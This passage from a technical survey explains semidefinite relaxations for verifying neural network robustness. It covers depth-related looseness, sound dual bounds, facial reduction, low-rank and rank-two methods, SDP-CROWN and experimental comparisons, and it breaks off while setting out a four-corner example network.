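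### How depth compounds the loss

Zhang explains the effect of depth with the network ReLU(ReLU(x)), which computes the same function as ReLU(x). In the one-layer relaxation, the final output must lie in a ball around the target. With two layers, this condition becomes a hyperbola for the first layer's output, which gives that output more room to move off the axis.

For y = 1, ρ < 1 and negative x̂, one can work out the difference exactly. If the first output z makes an angle θ with ξ, the nearest input vector is at distance |z| + |x̂| cos θ. The hyperbola allows cos θ to be as small as (1 − ρ²)/|z| − ρ. Minimising over |z| gives these conditions for tightness:

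```
one layer:     |x̂| < (1 − ρ)/ρ
two layers:    |x̂| < (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)
```

At x̂ = −1, the one-layer relaxation is tight for every ρ below 1/2, but the two-layer relaxation is not tight for any of these values. At ρ = 0.4, the true distance is 1.6. The one-layer relaxation gives this value exactly, while the two-layer relaxation gives 1.43. This proof covers one small network. For general deep networks, Zhang offers a geometric explanation and proves tightness only in the trivial case where x̂ already meets the condition.

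The loss can keep growing with depth, even with bounds on the hidden neurons. Extend the one-neuron example by applying ReLU repeatedly before subtracting x/2. The exact maximum over [−1, 1] remains 1/2, but the canonical relaxation gives:

| Hidden layers | Canonical bound (exact value 1/2) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.625 |
| 3 | about 0.665 |
| many | approaches 0.75 |

To see why, let q be the mean output of the first layer. The relaxation requires q ≤ (1 + m)/2, so −m/2 is at most 1/2 − q. The bound on the hidden neuron limits its mean square to q, so its vector has length at most √q. Each later ReLU can turn the vector towards ξ by some angle δ, which shortens it by the factor cos δ. A single turn raises the mean to at most (q + √q)/2, so the objective is at most 1/2 + (√q − q)/2, whose maximum is 5/8, at q = 1/4. Many small turns together barely shorten the vector, so the mean approaches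 √q and the objective approaches √q − q + 1/2, whose maximum is 3/4.

The missing non-negativity constraints account for this loss. Multiplying the second layer's equation λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻ = λ₁⁺ by λ₂⁻ gives

```
Λ[λ₁⁺, λ₂⁻] = −Λ[λ₂⁻, λ₂⁻].
```

If the left side cannot be negative, λ₂⁻ is zero and the second ReLU is exact. The doubly non-negative relaxation therefore gives 1/2 at every depth. A verifier that detects that the later neurons are always active also avoids the loss, by replacing their outputs with their inputs.

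Experiments on trained networks support the same conclusion, though less strongly than a proof would. On the convolutional network where the one-layer relaxation was tight in all 1,000 instances, Zhang found no tight instance with two or more layers. The solver searches only locally, so it can miss an existing rank-one solution, although in Zhang's experience it finds one whenever the relaxation is tight. A higher-rank solution also does not show how large the gap is.

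## Solving the relaxation and checking that its bound can be trusted

A semidefinite solver stops at an approximate solution, so the number it returns is not the relaxation's true minimum p. Suppose a network is safe only if its output stays at 0 or above, but OPT = −0.1 and p = −0.3. A solver that stops early might return a feasible lifted matrix with value 0.05. Every feasible value is at least p, but this one is also above OPT, so a verifier that reported it as a lower bound would wrongly declare the network safe. If the matrix also slightly violates some equations, its value may be above or below p. In the constraint-removal experiment of Brown and colleagues, SCS returned finite numbers for relaxations whose true minimum is −∞.

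### Valid bounds come from the dual

Write M for the lifted matrix, ⟨C, M⟩ for the objective and ⟨Aᵢ, M⟩ = bᵢ for the equations, where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. Choose any multipliers yᵢ and any matrix N with non-negative entries, and let S = C − Σ yᵢAᵢ − N. Then every feasible M of the doubly non-negative relaxation satisfies

```
⟨C, M⟩ = Σ yᵢbᵢ + ⟨N, M⟩ + ⟨S, M⟩.
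```

The second term is non-negative because M has no negative entries. If S is positive semidefinite, the third term is also non-negative, so Σ yᵢbᵢ is a lower bound on p and hence on OPT. This bound holds however the multipliers were found, even if the solver has not converged, though better multipliers bring it closer to p.

A numerical solver usually returns an S whose smallest eigenvalue is slightly negative, say −ε. In that case ⟨S, M⟩ is at least −ε times the trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries. For a forward pass, the trace is the sum of the squares of all the variables, which has a known upper limit R² because the inputs are bounded. Therefore

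```
OPT ≥ Σ yᵢbᵢ − εR².
```

Chiu and Zhang (2022) prove a bound of this form for the canonical relaxation in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*. In the one-neuron example, which maximises ReLU(x) − x/2 over [−1, 1], the trace is 3x² + 3, so R² = 6. An eigenvalue error of 10⁻⁶ therefore raises the upper bound by at most 6 × 10⁻⁶.

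### A first-order method that works only in the dual

*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* builds a whole verifier, called SDP-FO, on this principle. It solves the canonical relaxation, written as a maximisation, with every neuron rescaled to lie in [−1, 1]. Adding multiples of the constraints to the objective gives a quadratic function of the N neuron values x,

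```
c + gᵀx + xᵀHx/2 = c + x̃ᵀKx̃/2,     x̃ = (1, x),
```

where c, g, H and therefore K depend on the multipliers. If diag(κ) − K is positive semidefinite for some non-negative vector κ, the function is at most c + Σκᵢ/2, because no entry of x̃ has a square above 1. If the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − K is −ε, adding ε to every κᵢ repairs it and raises the bound by (N + 1)ε/2. The only conditions left on the multipliers and κ are that they be non-negative.

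The method then proceeds as follows.

1. Compute bounds on all neurons with a fast propagation method and rescale.
2. Estimate the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − K. The Lanczos algorithm needs only products of this matrix with vectors, each of which costs roughly as much as a forward and a backward pass through the network.
3. Hold the eigenvector fixed, take a gradient step in the multipliers and κ, and set any negative values to 0.
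4. After the last step, compute the smallest eigenvalue with a direct method and report the corrected bound.

The last step matters for soundness because an inaccurate eigenvector makes the bound too optimistic. For any unit vector v, vᵀ(diag(κ) − K)v is at least the smallest eigenvalue, so an inaccurate eigenvector overestimates that eigenvalue and makes the correction too small. With 10,000 neurons, an undetected eigenvalue error of 10⁻⁴ would shift the bound by about 0.5. On a large convolutional network, the direct computation takes five minutes, compared with 0.2 seconds for each Lanczos estimate.

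The method's memory use grows in proportion to the number of neurons, whereas an interior-point solver would need about 10 petabytes for a network with 10,000 neurons. The table gives the percentage of 500 test images certified against perturbations of each pixel, except for the interior-point figure, which comes from the 2018 paper by Raghunathan and colleagues.

| Network | Attack fails | SDP-FO | Interior point | Triangle |
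|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, adversarially trained | 93.4 | 91.0 | 82 | 26.6 |
| MNIST, convolutional, adversarially trained | 95.2 | 87.8 | out of reach | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, about 10,000 neurons | 53.0 | 39.6 | out of reach | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, about 20,000 neurons | 64.0 | 32.8 | out of reach | 2.2 |

In the first row, the gain from 82% to 91% comes from tighter neuron bounds. With the same neuron bounds, SDP-FO is slightly looser than the interior-point method, as expected of a solver that stops early. The widening gap in the last row is harder to interpret, because a weak dual bound can come from either a loose relaxation or multipliers that are still poor. Each convolutional instance took up to three hours.

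### Why the doubly non-negative relaxation is never strictly feasible

A semidefinite program is strictly feasible if it has a positive definite feasible matrix M, meaning uᵀMu > 0 for every non-zero vector u. Interior-point methods move through such matrices, and many guarantees about multipliers assume that one exists. The doubly non-negative relaxation has no positive definite feasible matrix because of its paired constraints Vλ = v and VΛVᵀ = v².

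To see this, append −v to the row V and call the resulting column vector w. For any feasible lifted matrix M,

```
wᵀMw = VΛVᵀ − 2vVλ + v² = v² − 2v² + v² = 0.
```

Since M = BBᵀ for some real matrix B, this means that |Bᵀw|² = 0, so Bᵀw = 0 and Mw = 0. The vector w depends only on the network and the input set, so it is the same for every feasible matrix. Each independent linear equation contributes one such vector, which gives the rank limit found earlier. For the network with ten hidden neurons, the matrix has 31 rows and rank at most 16.

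Because the relaxation's feasible set is bounded, dual bounds are guaranteed to come arbitrarily close to p, but there may be no multipliers that attain it. In the one-neuron example, no copositive expression proves the bound 1/2. The doubly non-negative relaxation allows only some of those expressions, so it can't prove that bound either. The multipliers must therefore grow without limit as the bound approaches 1/2. The earlier copositive proof of 1/2 + ε uses a multiplier of 1/(16ε), which is 62,500 for ε = 10⁻⁶. Numbers this large are difficult for a double-precision solver to handle.

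### Facial reduction

Facial reduction removes the directions in which every feasible matrix is singular and restates the program on the remaining subspace. In general, each round solves an auxiliary problem to find such directions, and several rounds may be necessary. Paired constraints require no search because the vectors w are known. If the columns of a matrix U form a basis of all vectors orthogonal to every w, we can write M = UYUᵀ with a smaller positive semidefinite matrix Y. Every paired constraint then holds once the corner entry of M is 1.

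In terms of variables, this amounts to using the linear equations to eliminate some of them. The one-neuron example has s₁ = 1 − λ⁺ + λ⁻ and s₂ = 1 + λ⁺ − λ⁻, so three rows are enough. Averaging over inputs spread evenly across [−1, 1] gives the feasible matrix

```
        λ⁺    λ⁻    1
λ⁺     1/6    0    1/4
λ⁻      0    1/6   1/4
1      1/4   1/4    1
```

which is positive definite, with determinant 1/144. The reduced program is therefore strictly feasible, and its dual attains 1/2. The proof is the earlier identity that writes 2(1 − λ⁺ − λ⁻) as a square plus s₁s₂, where s₁ and s₂ now stand for their expressions in λ⁺ and λ⁻. Eliminating two variables has replaced an endless sequence of ever larger multipliers with one exact proof.

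The reduction shrinks the matrix from 31 rows to 16 for the network with ten hidden neurons, and from 3,557 rows to 1,779 for the digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The condition Λ ≥ 0 must still hold for every entry of UYUᵀ, so the program keeps its millions of inequalities.

The reduced program is strictly feasible whenever the true network states satisfy no linear equation beyond those already used, because averaging over inputs then gives a positive definite Y, as above. Otherwise, the program may need a second round of reduction. For example, if an input is never negative, the condition Λ ≥ 0 forces its negative part to be zero, so we can delete that variable. Neurons that are always active or always inactive can cause similar problems.

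### Depth and the canonical relaxation

The canonical relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues substitutes Wh + b for the pre-activation values, so it has no paired constraints to reduce. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* that solvers still have trouble with it on deep networks. They trained networks with 20 neurons per layer and computed how large the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible matrix can be. A positive value means the relaxation is strictly feasible. They tested 50 problems at each depth, on MNIST images reduced to 5 × 5 pixels, with a solver that used 512-bit arithmetic.

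| Layers | Problems solved | Average largest possible smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 98% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 98% | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 8 | 98% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 18% | −4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 12 | 2% | −8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 16 | 0% | −1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |

Ueda and colleagues call this loss of strict feasibility "interior-point vanishing". Their figures show a steep decline in the eigenvalue but do not establish that it reaches zero. Feasible matrices have no negative eigenvalues, so the last three averages contain errors larger than the values expected from the trend.

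In exact arithmetic, the canonical relaxation is normally strictly feasible at every depth. We can build a strictly feasible point from a forward pass that starts inside the input box, by giving each input a small spread across the factors in its own direction. In the sphere picture of a relaxed ReLU, if a neuron's pre-activation vector has some spread, its output vector can lie anywhere on a cap of the sphere, and some points of the cap have a component in a new direction. For an inactive neuron, such a point also satisfies any positive upper bound on the output if it is close enough to 0. Choosing these points layer by layer makes all the vectors linearly independent, so the lifted matrix is positive definite. The construction requires only that every neuron have a non-zero weight and a positive upper bound, and that the chosen pass keep active neurons strictly within their bounds.

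Ueda and colleagues' theoretical explanations do not contradict this. They prove that strict feasibility fails when a neuron has upper bound 0, and argue that no practical method finds every inactive neuron. But their preprocessing removes the neurons with upper bound 0, and any inactive neuron it misses has a positive computed bound, which still allows a positive definite matrix. They also prove an upper limit on the smallest eigenvalue, but that limit is at least the smallest squared norm of a neuron's weights and bias, so it does not explain the decline with depth. Still, an eigenvalue of 10⁻¹⁰ causes a solver much the same trouble as one of 0.

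### Five remedies

Ueda and colleagues then tried five changes on full-size MNIST images, with an ordinary double-precision solver:

- ε-SDP lets the complementarity constraint deviate from zero by up to 0.01.
- LeakySDP replaces complementarity with an inequality and allows slightly negative outputs, as a "leaky" ReLU does.
- B-Remove drops the bound constraints on hidden neurons.
- D-Scale rescales the variables by their upper bounds.
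- W-Scale rescales each layer's weights so that no neuron has a very small weight vector.

The first three enlarge the feasible set, so their bounds remain sound. The last two leave the true minimum unchanged. The table compares all five with the original canonical relaxation and the layer-wise version of Batten and colleagues. It gives the percentage of problems on which the primal and dual values came within 10⁻⁶ of each other. With two or four layers, every method solved every problem.

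| Method | 6 layers | 8 layers | 10 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Remove | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| ε-SDP | 100 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 24 |
| Canonical relaxation | 100 | 98 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| D-Scale | 100 | 88 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| W-Scale | 100 | 88 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| LeakySDP | 98 | 82 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer-wise relaxation | 100 | 82 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With the canonical relaxation, the solver failed to converge on 41% of all the problems. With B-Remove, it converged on 88% of those, though convergence alone does not prove a network safe. Scaling made little difference, and on eight-layer networks it did slightly worse than leaving the relaxation unchanged.

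Ueda and colleagues consider facial reduction but do not test it, because it requires solving further semidefinite programs that may themselves be unstable. They also exclude first-order methods because they cannot guarantee optimality. This is a good reason to exclude them when diagnosing strict feasibility, but it does not rule them out for verification, where a corrected dual bound is valid even if the solver has not converged.

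### Do bounds on neurons help or harm?

Ueda and colleagues conclude that bound constraints on hidden neurons are not beneficial and harm feasibility. But the 2018 certificates of Raghunathan and colleagues depended on such constraints, and SDP-FO improved markedly with tighter ones. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because adding a valid constraint can never lower p but can shrink the feasible set until a solver cannot compute p accurately. A constraint may therefore improve the relaxation but worsen the value the solver returns.

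Researchers still disagree about how much the constraints tighten the relaxation. Ueda and colleagues report that B-Remove caused no major loss compared with the layer-wise relaxation. However, they averaged the loss only over problems that every method solved, which nearly excludes networks of ten or more layers. Their layers had 20 neurons, while the largest layers in the 2018 experiments had 500.

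The loss can be substantial even with one neuron per layer. In the earlier example that applies ReLU repeatedly before subtracting x/2, dropping the bounds on hidden neurons raises the canonical bound for two layers from 0.625 to √2/2 ≈ 0.707. The limit for many layers rises from 0.75 to √5/2 ≈ 1.118, while the exact maximum stays at 1/2. The claim that these constraints are not beneficial is therefore too general. A verifier can solve the relaxation with and without them and keep the better dual bound, since both bounds are valid.

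### Low-rank factorisation

Burer and Monteiro proposed writing the large matrix M as YYᵀ, where Y has as many rows as M but only r columns, and optimising over the entries of Y instead. M is then automatically positive semidefinite. Chiu and Zhang apply this factorisation to the canonical relaxation. For a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons, the lifted matrix M has about 490,000 distinct entries, but a factor Y with ten columns has fewer than 10,000.

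The price is that the problem is no longer convex. Limiting the rank to r gives a minimum φᵣ, and these minima form a ladder from the original problem to the convex relaxation:

```
OPT = φ₁ ≥ φ₂ ≥ … ≥ p
```

A local solver may stop at a point that is not a global minimum, and the value there is not a valid lower bound. Similarly, when maximising ReLU(x) − x/2 over [−1, 0.5] with r = 1, a solver can stop at x = 0.5, where the value is 0.25, although the maximum is 0.5, at x = −1.

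To solve this, Chiu and Zhang keep the multipliers that the local solver returns along with Y. Every rank-limited problem has the same dual as the convex relaxation, so substituting the multipliers into the eigenvalue-corrected formula gives a valid bound on OPT. This certified bound can never exceed p. The rank limit makes the problem tighter in theory, as they emphasise, but its benefit for certification is that it reduces computation.

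If S is positive semidefinite and the multipliers satisfy the usual optimality conditions, YYᵀ is a global minimum of the convex relaxation. If S has a negative eigenvalue, adding its eigenvector to Y as a new column gives a direction along which the objective decreases, and the search continues with rank r + 1. This procedure, called the Riemannian staircase, works reliably if the multipliers at each point are unique. The linear independence constraint qualification (LICQ), which requires the gradients of the active constraints to be linearly independent, guarantees this uniqueness. Chiu and Zhang prove that LICQ holds for the canonical relaxation, provided that the solver does not stop exactly at the corner of a ReLU.

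They tested the low-rank method, with rank at most 10, on adversarially trained networks that Salman and colleagues had used to demonstrate the barrier for triangle relaxations. On one network, with perturbations limited in Euclidean length, attacks failed on 77.4% of images. Verifiers based on the triangle relaxation certified 20.9%, the branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN certified 67.2% within its time limit, and the low-rank method certified 76.2%. The low-rank result also depends on neuron bounds from a propagation method.

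### Rank two for the doubly non-negative relaxation

Zhang and colleagues extend the factorisation to the doubly non-negative relaxation by requiring every entry of YYᵀ to be non-negative. They fix the number of columns of Y at two, so its rows are vectors in the plane, and any two of them form an angle of at most 90°. The rows therefore all lie in a quarter of the plane, and a rotation makes all their coordinates non-negative without changing YYᵀ. So every feasible matrix of rank two is completely positive.

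The rank-two problem therefore has the same minimum as the exact program, OPT, and each of its feasible points is a mixture of at most two forward passes. The value of a local solution is thus an upper bound on OPT, like the value found by an attack. It equals OPT whenever the search finds a global minimum, even if the doubly non-negative relaxation is not exact. Comparing such values with semidefinite lower bounds, as Zhang and colleagues do in their plots, does not by itself measure the tightness of a relaxation. The value becomes a verification bound only if the certificate succeeds, which requires p = OPT. If the relaxation has a gap, so that p < OPT, a factor needs at least three columns to reach p. The five-variable ring matrix has rank three and lies outside the completely positive cone, so three columns can be enough to leave the cone.

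### Finding a certificate when multipliers are not unique

The LICQ fails for the doubly non-negative relaxation. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the many non-negativity constraints that are active at once. In the network with ten hidden neurons, Y has 62 entries. At a single forward pass, at least 13 of the 31 variables are zero, so at least 325 of the 496 distinct entries of YYᵀ are zero. Each zero entry is an active constraint, and the gradients of 325 constraints cannot be linearly independent in 62 unknowns.

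Paired constraints alone would also cause the failure. Every feasible Y satisfies Yᵀw = 0, so the gradient of |Yᵀw|² is zero at every feasible point. Because |Yᵀw|² is a combination of the two paired constraints and the corner constraint, the gradients of these three constraints are linearly dependent there. One can therefore add any multiple of wwᵀ to S without violating the optimality conditions.

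Because the local solver returns only one of many valid sets of multipliers, a negative eigenvalue of S may just mean that it returned the wrong set. Zhang and colleagues search the whole family for the best one:

```
maximise    θ
subject to  S − θI is positive semidefinite
            SY = 0
            each multiplier of a non-negativity constraint has the right sign,
            and is 0 if its entry of YYᵀ is positive
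```

If the maximum is at least 0, YYᵀ is a global minimum of the relaxation. The maximum can never exceed 0, because SY = 0 gives S a zero eigenvalue, so the test can pass only when the maximum is exactly 0. Zhang and colleagues therefore relax the conditions by amounts taken from the solver's own errors. Using the multipliers in the eigenvalue-corrected bound would avoid this threshold, since a small negative θ would only loosen the bound slightly.

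The search is a semidefinite program with a matrix as large as the original one. Zhang and colleagues solve it with an interior-point method to show that certificates exist, and leave a faster search to future work. The search can stop before reaching optimality, because any multipliers that make S positive semidefinite suffice. Facial reduction would help here too, because on the reduced space S has 16 rows instead of 31 and the freedom to add multiples of wwᵀ disappears.

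As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a failed search for multipliers proves that Y is not optimal only under a condition such as strict feasibility. Their relaxation, as written, is not strictly feasible. In the one-neuron example, no multipliers attain the optimal value of 1/2, so even the true optimum has no exact certificate. For such a program, a failed search is inconclusive unless one first applies facial reduction and the reduced program is strictly feasible.

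In experiments on 100 random networks per architecture, the rank-two method found the doubly non-negative optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on width and depth. It succeeded in 95% of cases for networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, and the certificate confirmed each success. The canonical relaxation became steadily looser as the networks grew wider or deeper. In 0.075% of all queries, the value matched the exact answer but the certificate failed. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to time limits.

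They also compared solving times on networks with k hidden layers of k neurons. The interior-point solver ran out of memory at k = 11, where the network has 143 neurons including inputs and outputs, while the rank-two solve's time grew much more slowly. All weights were 1 and the input set was a single point, so the test shows how problem size affects the solver but gives little evidence about a realistic search. The comparison also leaves out the certificate, which would require the large matrix again.

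### SDP-CROWN

*SDP-CROWN* uses a semidefinite relaxation to improve linear bound propagation, a method that needs less computation, without solving a large semidefinite program for each network. Linear bound propagation works backwards from the output, replacing each layer's ReLUs with a linear function that lies below the quantity of interest, until only a linear function of the input remains. The minimum of that function is easy to compute. A version called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the linear functions by gradient ascent, but requires the functions to be valid lower bounds on a box. If the true input set is a ball of radius ρ in n dimensions, the box around it has corners at distance √n ρ from the centre.

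For one layer, the task is to find an offset h with cᵀReLU(z) ≥ gᵀz + h for every z in the ball around z̄, where c comes from the layers above and g is a slope vector. For any η > 0, the expression

```
cᵀReLU(z) − gᵀz + (η/2)(|z − z̄|² − ρ²)
```

is at most cᵀReLU(z) − gᵀz inside the ball, because the last term is not positive there. It splits into separate problems for the individual zᵢ. Minimising each one over positive and negative values gives

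```
h = −½ [ η(ρ² − |z̄|²) + Σ φᵢ²/η ],
φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − ηz̄ᵢ,  gᵢ + ηz̄ᵢ,  0).
```

*SDP-CROWN* derives the same formula by relaxing the positive and negative parts of each zᵢ and taking the dual. The only new parameter per layer is η, whereas the number of unknowns in a full semidefinite method grows with the square of the layer's width.

The original method then processes a network in these steps, according to Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*:

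1. Carry an ellipsoid with axes parallel to the coordinates forward through each layer's linear map, and enclose the result in another such ellipsoid. Also compute an interval for each neuron.
2. Take the slopes g from α-CROWN, and replace its offset with the one that is valid on the ellipsoid.
3. Substitute the layer's linear map into the linear function and repeat for the layer before.
4. Minimise the final function over the input ball, and improve the slopes and the values of η by gradient ascent.

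Like every dual bound, the result is valid after any number of ascent steps.

For a ball centred at 0, the best η gives an offset of −ρ times the Euclidean length of the vector with entries min(cᵢ − gᵢ, gᵢ, 0). Bound propagation gives −ρ times the sum of the absolute values of the same entries. The second offset is larger in magnitude by a factor of at most √n, which is the theoretical gain. (The *SDP-CROWN* paper says "at least" in one place, but its theorem gives "at most".) This factor applies only to the offset, and the final bound improves by less. In the earlier example of −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the unit ball, with both slopes equal to −1/2, the offset improves from −1 to −0.707. Minimising the linear part over the ball contributes another −0.707, so the complete bound improves from −1.707 to the exact −1.414. For n such terms, the complete bound improves by a factor of (√n + 1)/2.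 The theorem covers a single ReLU layer, and the evidence for a gain on deeper networks is experimental.

On the largest network tested, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of 200 images at 73 seconds per image. Attacks showed that at most 72.5% could be certified. α-CROWN certified 2.5%, and the branch-and-bound verifier β-CROWN certified 5% at 289 seconds per image. However, the networks had been trained to have small Lipschitz constants, so their outputs change slowly with their inputs. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants was enough to certify 47.5%.

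SDP-CROWN is also somewhat looser than a full semidefinite relaxation. On a small fully connected MNIST network, it certified 32.5% of images in 2.5 seconds per image, while the low-rank method of Chiu and Zhang certified 53% in 0.3 hours, close to the limit of 54%. The branch-and-bound method β-CROWN certified 36%, and a version with cutting planes certified 41%.

### Semidefinite methods beside branch-and-bound

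*Affine-Image Propagation* addresses networks without small Lipschitz constants. A weight matrix generally tilts an ellipsoid, and enclosing the tilted shape in an axis-aligned ellipsoid can greatly widen it in its narrow directions. The new method keeps the tilted shape and optimises the slopes freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN. Keeping the shape requires a large, dense matrix to be positive semidefinite. Chiu and colleagues replace this requirement with a scaled diagonal-dominance condition, which a graphics processor can check with little computation. The condition applies to the proof, so the bound stays sound.

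The table gives the percentage of images certified against perturbations of limited Euclidean length. The first two networks were trained to have small Lipschitz constants, and the last two were not. BICCOS is a branch-and-bound verifier that adds cutting planes.

| Network | Attack limit | Original SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branching | β-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
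| MNIST, fully connected | 50.5 | 32.5 | 44 | 49.5 | 39 | 40.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 65,000 neurons | 72.5 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 6 | 6 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 98.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 63.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 12.5 | 13.5 |

The branching methods had 150 seconds per instance. On the last network, the affine-image method without branching certified about three times as many images as either competitor. It can also be combined with branching by running it inside the α,β-CROWN framework, where it replaces only the computation of each case's bound.

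These comparisons come from the developers of the semidefinite methods and concern Euclidean balls, where bound propagation is known to be weak. Chiu and colleagues themselves describe bound propagation as highly effective for boxes, in which each input varies independently. Bound propagation also dominates the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition: α,β-CROWN won in 2021 and 2022, and *SDP-CROWN* notes that many of the highly ranked entrants rely on bound propagation because it scales to large networks. Ueda and colleagues observed in 2025 that leading verifiers seldom use semidefinite relaxations. The usual explanation is the amount of computation they require, but Ueda and colleagues suggested numerical failure on deep networks as a more fundamental cause. SDP-CROWN and its successor avoid both problems by never forming the lifted matrix, but they give up most of the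 constraints that make the doubly non-negative relaxation tight.

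## Finding the cause of a large gap and reducing it

If a rule requires the output to stay at or above d and a verifier returns a bound p below d, either the network is unsafe or the relaxation is too loose. A solver that hasn't converged can also make p too low, so p should be a corrected dual bound. The checks that need the least computation come first, in this order: searching for a real violation, examining the lifted matrix for conditions that the relaxation fails to enforce, and testing whether the bound is already exact. The remaining remedies require solving larger problems or many more of them.

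### Running the network to bracket the gap

The output at any permitted input is at least OPT. If U is the lowest output found so far, then

```
p ≤ OPT ≤ U
```

and the relaxation gap is at most U − p. If U < d, the network is unsafe and the diagnosis is over. If p < d ≤ U, the question is still open, and U − p limits how much any tightening can raise the bound.

The first input to try is λ₀⁺ − λ₀⁻, read from the last column of the lifted matrix. It is permitted, up to solver error, because the input inequalities hold at least on average. But it is an average over the factors, and the network's output there can be far from the average output. The next step is therefore to run an attack, starting from this input and others.

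For example, the ring network adds up the distances between neighbours among five inputs in [−1, 1], and its exact maximum is 8. The canonical relaxation gives an upper bound of 9.51. The column of its solution gives the input 0, where the output is also 0, so this input only shows that the gap is at most 9.51. An attack that reaches the corner (1, −1, 1, −1, 1) finds the value 8, so the gap is at most 1.51.

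### Symptoms in the lifted matrix

Each linear equation Vλ = v has a residual, v² − 2vVλ + VΛVᵀ, which is the left side of the merged equation. If the residual is positive even though Vλ = v, the equation holds only on average. Adding up the residuals by layer shows where the relaxation misrepresents the network. The square root of a residual is the typical error in the corresponding neuron's pre-activation value, so even a residual of 10⁻⁴ means a typical error of 0.01, which later weights can magnify.

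A negative entry Λ[i, j] means that at least one factor has entries of opposite signs in positions i and j. The canonical relaxation has no separate variables for the negative parts or slacks, but both are linear in the variables it does have. The negative part is z − ẑ, and the slacks are u − x and x − l. If the rows of a matrix T hold the coefficients of these expressions, TMTᵀ is the lifted matrix M extended to include them.

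In the two-neuron example of Raghunathan and colleagues, the negative entry noted earlier appears in this extended matrix and is about −0.29ε². If imposing Λ ≥ 0 on every entry takes too much computation, a verifier can impose it only on the entries that violate it, solve again and repeat.

| Symptom | Meaning | Constraint to add |
|---|---|---|
| Positive residual in a layer equation | The equation holds only on average | Its self-quadratic partner, or Wh + b in place of ẑ |
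| Positive residual in an input equation | Factors may use inputs outside the set | Its self-quadratic partner, or the product of the input's two bounds |
| Λ[i, j] < 0 | Some factor has entries of opposite signs | Λ[i, j] ≥ 0 |
| Λ[z, z] > ûz | Some factor violates the neuron's bounds | Lifted form of z(û − z) ≥ 0 |
| λ⁺/û + λ⁻/(−l̂) > 1 | The mean output lies above the triangle | Upper side of the triangle |

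Multiplying a neuron's constraint by itself does not tighten the canonical relaxation, because *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* proves that the relaxation already implies the lifted form of (z − ẑ)² ≥ 0. Products of different constraints can tighten it, as those that Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio added between layers did. The paper's conclusion that cuts formed by multiplying linear constraints only increase computation time is therefore broader than its proof supports.

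The gap can be real even when none of these symptoms appear. In the canonical solution for the ring, every input is a unit vector x perpendicular to ξ. Its slack vectors ξ − x and ξ + x are at 45° to ξ, and so are its two parts, which we can take to be (ξ + x)/2 and (ξ − x)/2. Both parts of each hidden neuron are also at 45° to ξ. Two vectors within 45° of the same axis are at most 90° apart, so the extended matrix has no negative entries. It also satisfies every equation of the exact program.

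The doubly non-negative relaxation therefore gives 9.51 as well. Its gap on this network of ten hidden neurons comes entirely from the difference between the doubly non-negative cone and the completely positive cone.

### Rank and non-negative factors as tests of exactness

If the solution has rank one, the bound is exact. The lifted matrix is then the outer product of (λ, 1) with itself, so λ satisfies the original constraints and its objective value p is at least OPT. Since p ≤ OPT as well, p = OPT.

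The converse fails, as the rank-two average in the one-neuron example showed. Interior-point solvers tend to return an optimal solution of the highest available rank, so they produce rank one only when the optimal solution is unique. Brown and colleagues, who call a relaxation tight whenever its optimal value equals OPT, give this as the reason for Zhang's stricter definition.

A non-negative factorisation is a more general test. If the relaxation includes every equation of the exact program and its optimal matrix is a sum of outer products of non-negative vectors, then that matrix is feasible for the exact program. This gives p ≥ OPT, so again p = OPT. Dividing each factor by its weight gives a worst-case forward pass.

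Passing this test is not necessary for exactness either. If the objective is constant, for instance, every feasible matrix is optimal, including any that lie outside the completely positive cone. A failed search for non-negative factors is also inconclusive, because testing membership in that cone is NP-hard.

Measures of distance from rank one can also mislead. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* reports the trace gap, which is the total variance of the neuron values across the factors. In its experiments on Iris, a small data set of flower measurements, cuts lowered the average trace gap of a ten-layer network only from 31.15 to 27.09, but raised the share of certified inputs from 0% to 80%. A penalty method reduced the trace gap further, to 20.42, but certified no inputs. It allows only solutions whose output doesn't vary across the factors, and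 the false solution for the ring already meets that condition.

### The four-corner network

Brown and colleagues give an example of an exact solution with rank above one. The network has two inputs in [−1, 1], three hidden layers and one output:

```
h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)       h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₃ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)      h₄ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + 2.1)      g₂ = ReLU(h₂ − h₁)
g₃ = ReLU(h₃ + 2.1)      g₄ = ReLU(h₄ − h₃)

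r₁ = ReLU(g₁ + g₂)       r₂ = ReLU(g₃ + g₄ − g₁ − g₂)

y = 2.1 − r₁ − r₂
```

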